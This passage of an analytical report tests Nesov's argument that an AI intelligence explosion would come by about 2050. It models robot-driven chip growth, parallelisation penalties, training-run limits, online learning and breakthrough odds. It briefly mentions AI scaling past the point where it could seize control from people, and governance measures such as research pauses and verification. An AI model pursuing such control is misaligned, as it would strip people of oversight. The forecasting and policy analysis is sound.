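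The loops add up because the amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, 0.3 doublings of chip performance and, through higher output and investment, 0.2 doublings of the number of chips. No loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they turn one doubling of AI labour into 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 more, which is above the threshold of 1. Returns to software research below 1 would therefore rule out a software-only explosion, but not an explosion of AI progress as a whole.

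Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns have diminished much less in hardware. If AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output in their simulation would become infinite within six years.

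These low thresholds depend on the strong assumption that plenty of automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. If it can't, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and growth fades unless AI takes over those tasks quickly. Growth just above the threshold could also take many decades to become dramatic, so the 13% figure doesn't help set a date.

Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain it, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic literature, likewise find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, while automated research alone might not. This supports Nesov's choice of robots for estimating a latest date, because robots can multiply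 even if AI is bad at inventing things.

### Whether robots can make chips as fast as they make robots

A thousandfold increase in robots won't produce a thousandfold increase in compute if a machine needed to make chips multiplies more slowly. Advanced chips need nanometre precision, whereas the reducers in robots need only micrometre tolerances and no cleanroom. ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers for its EUV machines, such as Zeiss for the mirrors, and much of the skill involved belongs to experienced engineers and may not be written down. If robot production doubled every year while the number of EUV machines grew by 30% a year, then after ten years robot production would have grown about a thousandfold but the number of EUV machines only about 14-fold.

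Input-output tables are a poor guide to this problem because they record a lithography machine mainly by its price. In these tables, a machine that takes years to learn to build can look much the same as an equally expensive one that any competent factory could make.

Long construction times are a less serious problem than a shortage of skill. An advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build, but robots could start more factories every year, so chip output would grow along with industry after a delay. Nesov's dates may already include part of that delay, since he starts counting doublings only after the industrial conversion. Growth itself would slow if nearly all equipment took that long to build. In the simple equation, a four-year delay throughout industry lengthens the doubling time from one year to 2.7 years.

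Industry could also do without EUV machines. TSMC used older lithography to print the A100 chips that trained GPT-4, and each A100 does about an eighth as much computation as one of the Blackwell chips planned for Abilene. Making up that factor of eight takes three doublings, or three years if industry doubles yearly. The gap with the chips of 2040 would be wider, and older chips use more electricity for the same work, but each further factor of two adds only one year. Failing to multiply EUV machines would therefore delay the thousandfold increase by several years rather than prevent it.

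### What could move the date

One reader who thought Nesov's dates too late argued that robotics had grown fivefold in 20 years, to about $50 billion, and that optimists expect it to reach $2.5 trillion by 2035 without superintelligence. Robotics would then be as large as the car industry near the start of Nesov's range of 2034 to 2039. But it would have to grow by more than 50% a year, compared with about 8% in the past. Nesov replied in the discussion below *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* that data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after AI became clearly profitable. If investors build robot factories early, the explosion comes sooner.

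Tasks that robots can't do would push the date back. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks can move to the ones that remain. He expects AI to have learned those tasks by then. But 20-fold growth is just over four doublings, and 1,000-fold growth is about ten. Without more workers, the last five or six doublings would require people's share of the work to fall to about one task in 1,000.

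Materials are a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would hardly slow growth. Binder expects only oil to run short.

Supplying the energy could be harder. If AI chips drew 200 gigawatts when the doublings began, 1,000 times as many would need 200,000 gigawatts, more than 50 times the electricity the world generates now. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about five million square kilometres, roughly half the area of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the energy and land needed, but a project on that scale would require many permits.

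Permits and regulation would also delay the date, and under a worldwide ban there would be no such date. Binder thinks a ban is unlikely to last, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for robots than for advanced chips, because a country that allowed chip production might not be able to buy lithography machines or learn to make them.

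The need for real-world data could delay the start. Developers train robots partly on recordings of people operating them, and only working robots can show how a machine fails after months in a real factory. Simulation and larger fleets would help, but testing whether a part lasts a year may still take a year. If this stage took longer than the two to three years Nesov allows, the final date would move back by the same amount.

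## How far the date moves when the hardware assumptions change

The last stage of Nesov's argument consists of ten doublings, so the 2050 date depends heavily on how long each one takes. If compute doubles every D years, an M-fold gain takes

D × log₂(M) years

and log₂(1,000) is almost exactly 10. The table starts the robot-run industry in 2040, the latest date in Nesov's argument. It also shows a world that never builds useful robots, where compute just keeps growing from 2032 as people make more and better chips. Only the 2050 date is Nesov's. The rest is arithmetic with growth rates from the earlier sections.

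| How compute grows | Time for a thousandfold gain | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Robots from 2040, doubling every 6 months | 5 years | 2045 |
| Robots from 2040, doubling every year | 10 years | 2050 |
| Robots from 2040, doubling every 2 years | 20 years | 2060 |
| Robots from 2040, doubling every 3 years | 30 years | 2070 |
| No robots, 1.56-fold a year from 2032 | 15.5 years | 2047 |
| No robots, 1.4-fold a year from 2032 | 20.5 years | 2052 |
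| No robots, 1.2-fold a year from 2032 | 38 years | 2070 |
| No robots, 1.1-fold a year from 2032 | 72 years | 2104 |

Without robots, the thousandfold gain comes in 2052, only two years after Nesov's date. This assumes that spending on chips stays level and that computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, which is Nesov's figure. Epoch AI puts that growth at 1.35-fold, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47, which gives 2055 and a range of 2050 to 2063.

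Chips may not keep getting cheaper for two more decades, because transistors are hardly shrinking any more. If the improvement slows to 1.1-fold a year, the wait for cheap enough chips lasts until the next century, but robots could still make more of the chips that people already know how to make. Robots therefore matter mainly if chip progress stalls.

Nesov also leaves out the growth in compute while people were still building the robots. Compute growing 1.4-fold a year would increase 15-fold from 2032 to 2040. The robots would then need to increase it only another 68-fold, which takes about six doublings, so compute would reach 1,000 times its 2032 level in 2046. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* restarts the count when the robot industry is ready, which is suitably cautious for a latest date.

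### More compute and faster research

All these dates assume that 1,000 times the compute makes research 1,000 times faster. With a parallel penalty λ, the speedup is only 1,000^λ, which is 126-fold if λ is 0.7, 32-fold if it is 0.5 and 8-fold if it is 0.3.

Even this may be too generous. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a constant λ lets research go as fast as you like with enough researchers. In his counterexample, engineers try to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

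AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one faster. A million researchers are useful only if they can learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell concludes that a field can use only so many researchers at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise that number. If those tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or research settles at a higher but steady rate of growth.

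He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write, without years of training. (They also share the same biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.)

Some of the first measurements come from experiments with teams of AI agents. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of different sizes spent six hours trying to reproduce existing software, including the document converter pandoc. One agent's version of pandoc passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%.

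The time teams took to reach the same score is more useful here. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, and since 16^0.4 ≈ 3, λ is about 0.4. This estimate is crude because the checks were half an hour apart. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses 0.4 as an example of a strong penalty, under which 50 times as many workers are worth only a fivefold increase in speed.

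Other experiments also found that extra agents help less and less:

- In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved 60 to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Agents organised in teams went on improving for longer.
- *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of 1 to 100 on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns.
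- In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three tasks out of four. The exception was the AI research task, improving the training of a small language model, where they brought no gain at all.

The last result is close to the experiment Trammell proposes, but four agents are too few to settle anything. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem in AI training and seeing how much faster they go.

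The success of 10,000 agents in solving the Navier–Stokes problem is not clear evidence that enormous teams work well. According to *Avalon-M1*, OpenAI's researchers decided which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. They never tried a single agent, so nobody knows how much of the speed came from using so many agents.

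I wouldn't read 0.4 as an estimate of λ for the 2040s. The experiments behind it lasted only hours, and the agents of 2040 should be better at working together. More compute would also buy more experiments as well as more agents. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the running time of experiments was the main obstacle to faster progress, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Extra chips speed up research almost in proportion while there is a backlog, but after that they help only if they can shorten each experiment.

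### How short a training run can get

The experiments that matter most to Nesov are full training runs. In each step of a run, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly. The next step can't begin until this adjustment is finished, so extra chips can shorten the run only by allowing larger batches, which reduces the number of steps, or by making each step faster.

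Larger batches work well up to a point. A batch gives an estimate of the direction in which to adjust the weights, and once that estimate is accurate enough, more text hardly improves it. A standard formula, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, discusses, relates the number of steps S to the amount of text N that a model needs to reach a given standard:

(S/S_min − 1) × (N/N_min − 1) = 1

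S_min is the fewest steps in which a model could be trained, and N_min is the least text it could be trained on. At the critical batch size, N_min/S_min, training takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum text. Even unlimited chips could only halve the number of steps from there, and getting within 1% of the minimum number of steps would take about 50 times as much text as training at the critical size.

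Schaipp notes that the formula fails for small batches, where it implies that the best batch is the smallest possible. In his own fit to hundreds of training runs, the best batch size is intermediate. Developers can use batches about twice that size before they waste more than 5% of their compute.

The best batch size grows with the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. In Schaipp's fit, the best batch size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.57, so training on ten times the data takes only 2.7 times as many steps.

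Better training methods help too. The critical batch size is tiny when training begins and then rises quickly, so batches can start small and grow along the way. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that this approach trained a small model in 43% fewer steps with no loss of quality. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, handles large batches better than the usual rule.

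Making each step faster is harder. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) simulated arranging chips for speed rather than for efficient use, and steps ran 1.67 to 3.75 times faster. For a model with 70 billion weights, the speedup stopped at 3.75 times, even when the model was split over more chips.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains why adding chips speeds up a training run by less than the increase in chips. When developers spread a run over more chips, each chip spends more of its time exchanging data with the others. In a typical case, efficiency falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a thousand times as many chips would make the run about 100 to 180 times faster.

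For a model with 100 blocks of layers, adding chips can't shorten a step below about 3.6 milliseconds. Each step requires 400 calculations one after another, and each calculation and the messages that follow it take at least about 9 microseconds.

Consider a run of 10²⁹ operations, a plausible size for the early 2030s. By the usual rule for dividing compute between model and data, it would use nearly 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens:

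| Batch size | Steps | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's usual assumption | 144 million | 6 days |
| 150 million tokens, from Schaipp's fit | 3.8 million | 4 hours |

The first estimate of the shortest run is 15 times shorter than three months, and the second is nearly 600 times shorter. Neither reaches the factor of 1,000 that Nesov assumes, and they correspond to a λ of about 0.4 and 0.9. The second estimate extrapolates far beyond the much smaller runs used for the fit. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers might reduce the delays tenfold, which would cut the shortest run to between half an hour and 15 hours. Reinforcement learning would add more waiting time.

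But an explosion may need far less than a 1,000-fold reduction. Forethought thinks a software explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still takes three months when AI takes over the research. It considers this much more plausible if training runs already take a month or less by then.

### If the missing methods are harder to find

A smaller λ delays the discovery, but by less than the figures for speed suggest, because research accumulates while compute is growing. If compute doubles every D years, research after t years goes 2^(λt/D) times as fast as at the start. Adding this up gives the time until AI systems have done R years' worth of research at the starting pace:

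T = (D/λ) × log₂(1 + R × ln 2 × λ/D)

Suppose the missing methods need 200 years of research and compute doubles every year. They arrive after about 7 years if λ is 1, 12 years if it is 0.5 and 18 years if it is 0.3. Starting from 2040, the dates are:

| λ | 200 years of research | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2047 | 2049 | 2053 |
| 0.7 | 2049 | 2053 | 2057 |
| 0.5 | 2052 | 2057 | 2064 |
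| 0.3 | 2058 | 2066 | 2077 |

The columns differ little. Unless R is small, doubling it adds only about D/λ years, which is one year at the top of the table and just over three at the bottom. Research speed doubles every D/λ years, so AI systems do about as much research in each such period as in all the earlier ones combined. If the problem is twice as hard, they therefore need roughly one more period.

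The bound changes little with the difficulty, which is the quantity we know least about. If λ is 1, raising the difficulty 50-fold, from 200 to 10,000 years of research, moves the date by less than six years.

D and λ enter the formula only as the ratio D/λ, so halving λ has the same effect as doubling D, the time compute takes to double. An economist who thinks industry will grow half as fast as Nesov expects would get the same date as a computer scientist who thinks research speeds up only with the square root of compute.

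If research speed has a fixed ceiling, the date depends on the difficulty of the problem again, as it does if an industrial explosion stops early. Research speed might have such a ceiling if the tools for coordinating researchers stopped improving. *Avalon-M1* mentions one study of organisations with over a thousand agents in which the gains levelled off in an S-shaped curve. By contrast, a constant λ, however small, only delays the date.

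### Which assumptions matter most

To compare the inputs, take a discovery that needs 1,000 years of research, with robots from 2040, compute doubling every year and λ at 1. It arrives in 2049, close to Nesov's own date. Each row changes one assumption:

| Changed assumption | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No robots, and compute grows only 1.1-fold a year from 2032 | 2080 | 30 years |
| λ is 0.3 | 2066 | 16 years |
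| Compute doubles every three years | 2064 | 14 years |
| The discovery is ten times as hard | 2053 | 3 years |
| The robot industry is ready two years late | 2051 | 2 years |

The order depends partly on how pessimistic each value is, and one could argue for different values. Still, the dates people argue about most, such as when AI will automate research or when robots will become useful, are near the bottom. Each year of delay in them delays the result by a year, and most plausible errors in them are a few years. The first row is so late because chip progress stalls. Without robots but with compute growing 1.4-fold a year from 2032, the date is still 2049.

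A valid bound has to use the unfavourable value of every input, so the combinations matter more than the rows that change one input. If either compute doubles every two years or λ is 0.5, the discovery comes in 2057, within Nesov's outer limit of 2060. If both are true, it comes in 2070. If compute doubles every three years and λ is 0.3, it comes in 2101, a delay of 52 years, although separately the two changes delay it by only 14 and 16 years.

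So I don't think 2050 is a safe upper bound, even if you accept the rest of the argument, because it assumes a λ at or near 1 and yearly doubling. A date around 2070 allows for a moderately lower λ and moderately slower doubling.

### Bans, pauses and wars

A permanent ban would leave no latest date, but the effect of a temporary pause depends on what it stops.

Suppose there are no robots, compute grows 1.4-fold a year from 2032, and λ is 1. If governments stopped AI research for the first ten years but chips continued to accumulate, a discovery that needs 1,000 years of research would come only about three months later. The pause would lose 83 years' worth of research, and by 2049 AI systems would be doing more than 300 years' worth every year. In practice, companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for research. In Nesov's scenario, the pause would also delay the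 robots, because AI systems have to learn how to run them.

Freezing the hardware delays the date much more. If nobody adds compute for ten years, the date moves nearly ten years later, or further if factories close and engineers leave the industry.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider measures of the first kind, such as limits on how far AI abilities may rise within a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also want tools for checking that countries keep to any agreement. Such measures could serve their purpose of buying time for safety work during a fast explosion. But a research pause that left chip production alone would do little to change a date in the 2040s unless it was still in force then.

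A war over the chip supply could move the date further, because so much of that supply depends on TSMC and ASML. The delay would depend on whether growth resumed afterwards, and how fast. Losing nine tenths of the world's compute would set it back by log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. Robot-run industry that doubled every year would make up the loss in just over three years. If it grew 1.4-fold a year, recovery would take about seven years, and at 1.1-fold about 24. If the war also destroyed the specialised suppliers and scattered the people who know how to build the machines, growth might not resume for a long time, and the date could not be calculated.

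The risk of war depends partly on AI progress. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. That temptation would grow as an explosion seemed closer, so the disruptions that Nesov sets aside may be most likely in the years when, by his argument, the explosion is due.

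## How a breakthrough would bring the date forward

A breakthrough would bring the explosion forward, whereas wars, bans and slow factories would delay it. Nesov's even odds of takeoff by 2032 depend largely on the chance of a breakthrough. In this report so far, "breakthrough" has meant a new method that removes a basic limit of present systems. That definition works for clear cases, but some past advances are hard to classify.

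### What counts as a breakthrough

Sparse models are clearly a refinement rather than a breakthrough. Each piece of text passes through only some of a sparse model's weights, so the model can be large and still take fairly little compute to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cuts the compute needed by about half, so a company with twice the compute could have done without it.

How big a breakthrough the transformer was depends on the scale at which you measure it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it cut the compute needed roughly sevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues find that its advantage grows with scale, and attribute to it 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the progress up to 2023 that they can account for. In a small enough test it would have looked like just another refinement. The same researchers add that some future methods might do worse than existing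 ones in small tests and better in large ones. The idea that ends slow learning could therefore already be in a paper whose method nobody has tried at scale. It makes sense to date a breakthrough from its first convincing large test, since it doesn't speed up progress before then.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is hard to classify as either a new method or a larger-scale use of an old one. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but when developers began rewarding language models on a large scale for correct answers in mathematics and programming, the models learned to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In 2023, someone setting a latest date based only on the methods of the day could reasonably have left it out. The no-breakthrough assumption therefore always depends on which methods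 are counted as existing. Nesov counts those available in 2026, which include this kind of training.

A long series of small gains is the hardest case. Suppose engineers halve the length of a training round every year through many minor improvements. A round that takes a month now would take less than a day after five years and about 40 minutes after ten. No single step would be a breakthrough, yet slow learning would be over. (Small gains tend to overlap, though. In one set of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving gave only 7.9-fold together.)

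For the 2050 argument, the most useful definition defines a breakthrough by its effect, as any advance, in one step or many, that lets AI systems gain lasting skills much faster than growth in compute would allow. "Much faster" has no exact value, but this matters little for a latest date, because if small gains are enough to cause the explosion by 2036, it still happens before 2050.

The unclear line between refinement and breakthrough is a bigger problem for the premises that require progress. Nesov's argument needs present methods to automate AI research by 2032 and to make robots useful soon afterwards. If either step required something as novel as reasoning models once were, a strict no-breakthrough assumption would rule it out, and the argument would lose a premise it depends on. It would be inconsistent to count such an advance as a refinement when it helps robots and as a breakthrough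 when it helps learning.

### Online learning

Nesov's main candidate for such a breakthrough is online learning. A model that kept what it learned as it worked could learn as fast as it reasons. At 100 times human speed, a year of study would take less than four days. A discovery that needed 200 years of theoretical research, each step building on the last, would take two years on existing chips, without robots. Experiments would not speed up, so the gain would be smaller for research that depends on them.

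The obvious approach is to keep training the model while people use it, but new training changes the same weights that store old skills, so the model loses some of them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since at least 1989. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two common workarounds. Developers either mix old training material in with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small extra layer on top.

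These workarounds haven't solved the problem. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static". Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much leading systems learn on the job. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. A system that works out the naming scheme early needs fewer queries later, until the database changes halfway through and some of that knowledge goes stale. The score compares a system that remembers earlier questions with the same system starting afresh each time:

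gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context and no special memory system, captured about 25% of the possible gain. Giving the same model a notepad instead lowered the figure to 18%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 9% and cost the most to run. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback. Companies have since released stronger models, so these numbers are probably somewhat low.

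*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, which had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology. One method, which changes only the model's instructions, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. With self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, the model finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. But self-distillation was poor at replacing facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning was best at that, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it. If continual learning is several abilities, as the paper concludes, there may be no single missing idea, and the solution may arrive as a series of advances that is hard to classify as a breakthrough or as ordinary progress.

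One sign of progress is the method in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which alternates use with a "sleep" phase. During sleep, the model copies recent knowledge from fast-changing parts of the network into newly activated weights in more stable parts. It then writes its own practice material and trains on it. The base model could answer 32% of questions about a passage it hadn't read. Ordinary training on the passage raised this to 33%, and the sleep method raised it to 49%. After 200 passages, the sleep method still reached 46%.

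An earlier method had already reached 47% and 43% in the same two tests, so the improvement is modest. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights. Remembering a passage is much easier than mastering a new way of doing research. Transformer notes that experimental systems are far below the scale of commercial ones, and that larger models may forget more.

Models may forget less than their answers suggest. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned twenty facts one after another. Sometimes a model stopped using an earlier fact in its answers, but the probabilities it assigned to different answers still showed a trace of it. Recovering knowledge that is still in the weights might be easier than preventing its loss. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two consider forgetting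 curable. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, but he and Javed also have a commercial interest in this view, since their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously.

Models may also be able to learn without changes to their weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that learning on the job is mostly a matter of giving a model the right context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience if text and audio are enough. If the record has to include screenshots, eight months would take 10 billion tokens. Starting from a context of a million tokens, ordinary refinement looks capable of a 40-fold increase but not a 10,000-fold one.

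AI companies' spending suggests that they don't expect a breakthrough soon. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that they pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments where models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If a human-like learner were close, training all those skills in advance would be a waste. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company could reasonably fund both the environments and research on such a learner, and the environments earn money now.

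### Learning from far fewer examples

According to *Baby Scale* (2026), children hear between 10⁷ and 10⁸ words during early development, while developers often train language models on 10¹² to 10¹³. The gap is a factor of 10,000 to a million. Closing even part of it would be another way to remove the slow-learning premise. If a model needed a thousandth of the practice to learn a skill, and each example took the same computation as now, training rounds would speed up as much as Nesov expects from a thousandfold increase in compute. Using less data would also avoid most of the difficulty of running training in parallel, because fewer steps would have to happen one after another.

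The comparison with children is limited because children also see, touch and act, and evolution prepared their brains for learning. A method that needs fewer examples could also need much more computation on each, in which case a round of training would be no shorter. It would still help where examples are slow to get, such as when a robot has to wait for a part to wear out.

*HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a model with a billion weights performs about as well as open models two to seven times its size, using roughly 100 to 900 times less training text and 96 to 432 times less computation. The model was trained on 40 billion tokens in 1.9 days on 16 chips, for about $1,500. If a hundredfold reduction carried over to the largest models, it would equal between six and seven of Nesov's ten doublings.

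That assumption is very uncertain. The model trained only on questions or instructions paired with answers, which are much closer to a benchmark than ordinary web pages are, so some of the gain may come from narrower training. It scored 61% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, far below the best models. But the experiment needs so few chips that a system with 100,000, the size of the largest in 2024, could run more than 6,000 like it at once.

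### Why a late discovery could spread faster

When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the chips needed to take full advantage of it didn't exist yet, so much of its benefit came later, with those chips. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or roughly 1,200-fold in the five years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

A method discovered in the 2030s could skip most of that wait. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov writes that such an invention "very quickly scales, given all the compute", and he thinks existing chips could already scale it past the point where AI could seize control from people. If GPT-4's training run took three months, the Abilene site could in principle repeat the computation in about 14 hours. By Nesov's estimates of chip growth, a company that made the discovery at the end of 2030 would have at least four times the hardware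 it had at the end of 2027.

Some improvements might not require a new model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current systems as having two excellent memories, the weights and the context, with no way to move information between them. If someone found a way, companies might be able to add it to models they had already trained.

Being able to use existing chips wouldn't remove every delay. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took years to learn how best to scale transformers, although automated researchers might need much less time. Serving the new systems could also be expensive. Companies now use one set of weights to serve many users at once, but a model that learned something different from each user would need separate weights, or at least a separate extra layer, for each one. This would be less of a problem for a company using the method for its own research,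 because it would want all its copies to share what they learned.

### Turning chances into dates

Nesov's 50% by 2032 can serve as a rough chance of a breakthrough. It isn't quite the right number, because he includes surprises from scaling, and because some breakthroughs wouldn't start an explosion. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2032 is six years. If the chance p is the same every year, then

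(1 − p)⁶ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 11%

The chance of a breakthrough after 2032 depends on whether that rate holds. The table gives the chance that a breakthrough has come by the end of each year. Only the 50% by 2032 is Nesov's, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Yearly chance after 2032 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 | Reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 61% | 66% | 71% | 2085 |
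| 11% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 2046 |
| 20% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 2040 |

All three rows have the same median, but the dates when they reach 90% differ by up to 45 years. So a latest date can't rely on a breakthrough, even if one seems likely in the next few years.

The rate could fall as growth in compute slows. Each increase in scale makes some new methods worth trying, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover and to use. Nesov expects the yearly chance to drop after 2032 for a similar reason.

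The estimated yearly chance of a breakthrough could also fall even if research conditions stayed the same. Suppose the missing idea is equally likely to be easy, with a 30% chance of discovery each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The chance of discovery by the end of 2032 is again 50%. But six years without a discovery would be strong evidence that the idea is hard, so the chance of finding it in 2033 would then be only about 5%. Estimated from the start, the total chance by 2045 would be 66%, the same as in the table's first row.

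Automated research could raise the yearly chance of a breakthrough. In Nesov's scenario, AI systems do all the work of AI research by 2032. They could aim at the benchmarks that now exist for online learning, and run thousands of small experiments. If even a modest advantage over human researchers raised the rate from 11% to 20% a year, the chance of reaching 2050 without a breakthrough would fall from 6% to under 1%. A rate of 3% would be unlikely to last if robots started multiplying the number of chips around 2040, because AI systems would then be doing decades' worth of research every year.

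### How often breakthroughs happen

Past breakthroughs offer a check on the 11%, but people disagree about how to count them. Nesov's remark that transformers took more than 60 years to invent suggests a rate of about 1.7% a year, which gives only a 10% chance by 2032 and 33% by 2050. (His own forecast is far higher, so he clearly doesn't treat the remark as an estimate.)

If transformers were useless on early computers, as one of his readers objected, the wait for them should be counted from when the hardware was ready. A reasonable date is 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 60 million weights, on two graphics cards. The wait was then five years rather than 60, which suggests about a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year, or a 74% chance by 2032.

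One event isn't enough to show which figure is right, but the two readings also differ about what drives discovery. If ideas were the bottleneck for 60 years, slower chip growth would barely delay breakthroughs, and millions of automated researchers might speed them up a lot. If hardware was the bottleneck, new ideas follow new chips, and a slowdown after 2028 would make breakthroughs rarer. The reader's objection therefore supports a high rate of breakthroughs while compute is growing and a lower rate later. Online learning may be an exception, because Nesov thinks the hardware for it already exists. If so, either somebody should find it fairly soon or it is harder to invent than the transformer was.

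Researchers also disagree about how much breakthroughs matter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds no clear slowdown in progress after the transformer appeared. If that is right, AI would advance almost as fast without breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues see long periods of small refinements between rare jumps, and think future progress may depend on new designs. Counting the transformer as the only breakthrough between 2012 and 2023 gives about a 9% chance of a breakthrough each year, and adding Chinchilla scaling gives 18%. That range happens to fit Nesov's forecast well.

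But neither of those changes ended slow learning. If we count from 1989, researchers have gone 37 years without ending it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (37 + 2), or about 2.6%.

Expert opinion is far more optimistic. In a January 2026 interview with Big Technology, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning and better memory, to match humans' general abilities. Later that year, he narrowed his forecast for AI with human-level abilities to two or three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Unless he has changed his mind about what is missing, he must expect the breakthroughs within that time. His company sells AI, so he may have a commercial interest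 in optimistic forecasts.

The main weakness of Laplace's rule here is that it treats a year of research in 1990 as equal to a year in 2026. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, the rule would have given about a 1% chance of a solution in 2026. This example is hand-picked, and many other old problems are still open. But 2026 was the first year in which thousands of AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes.
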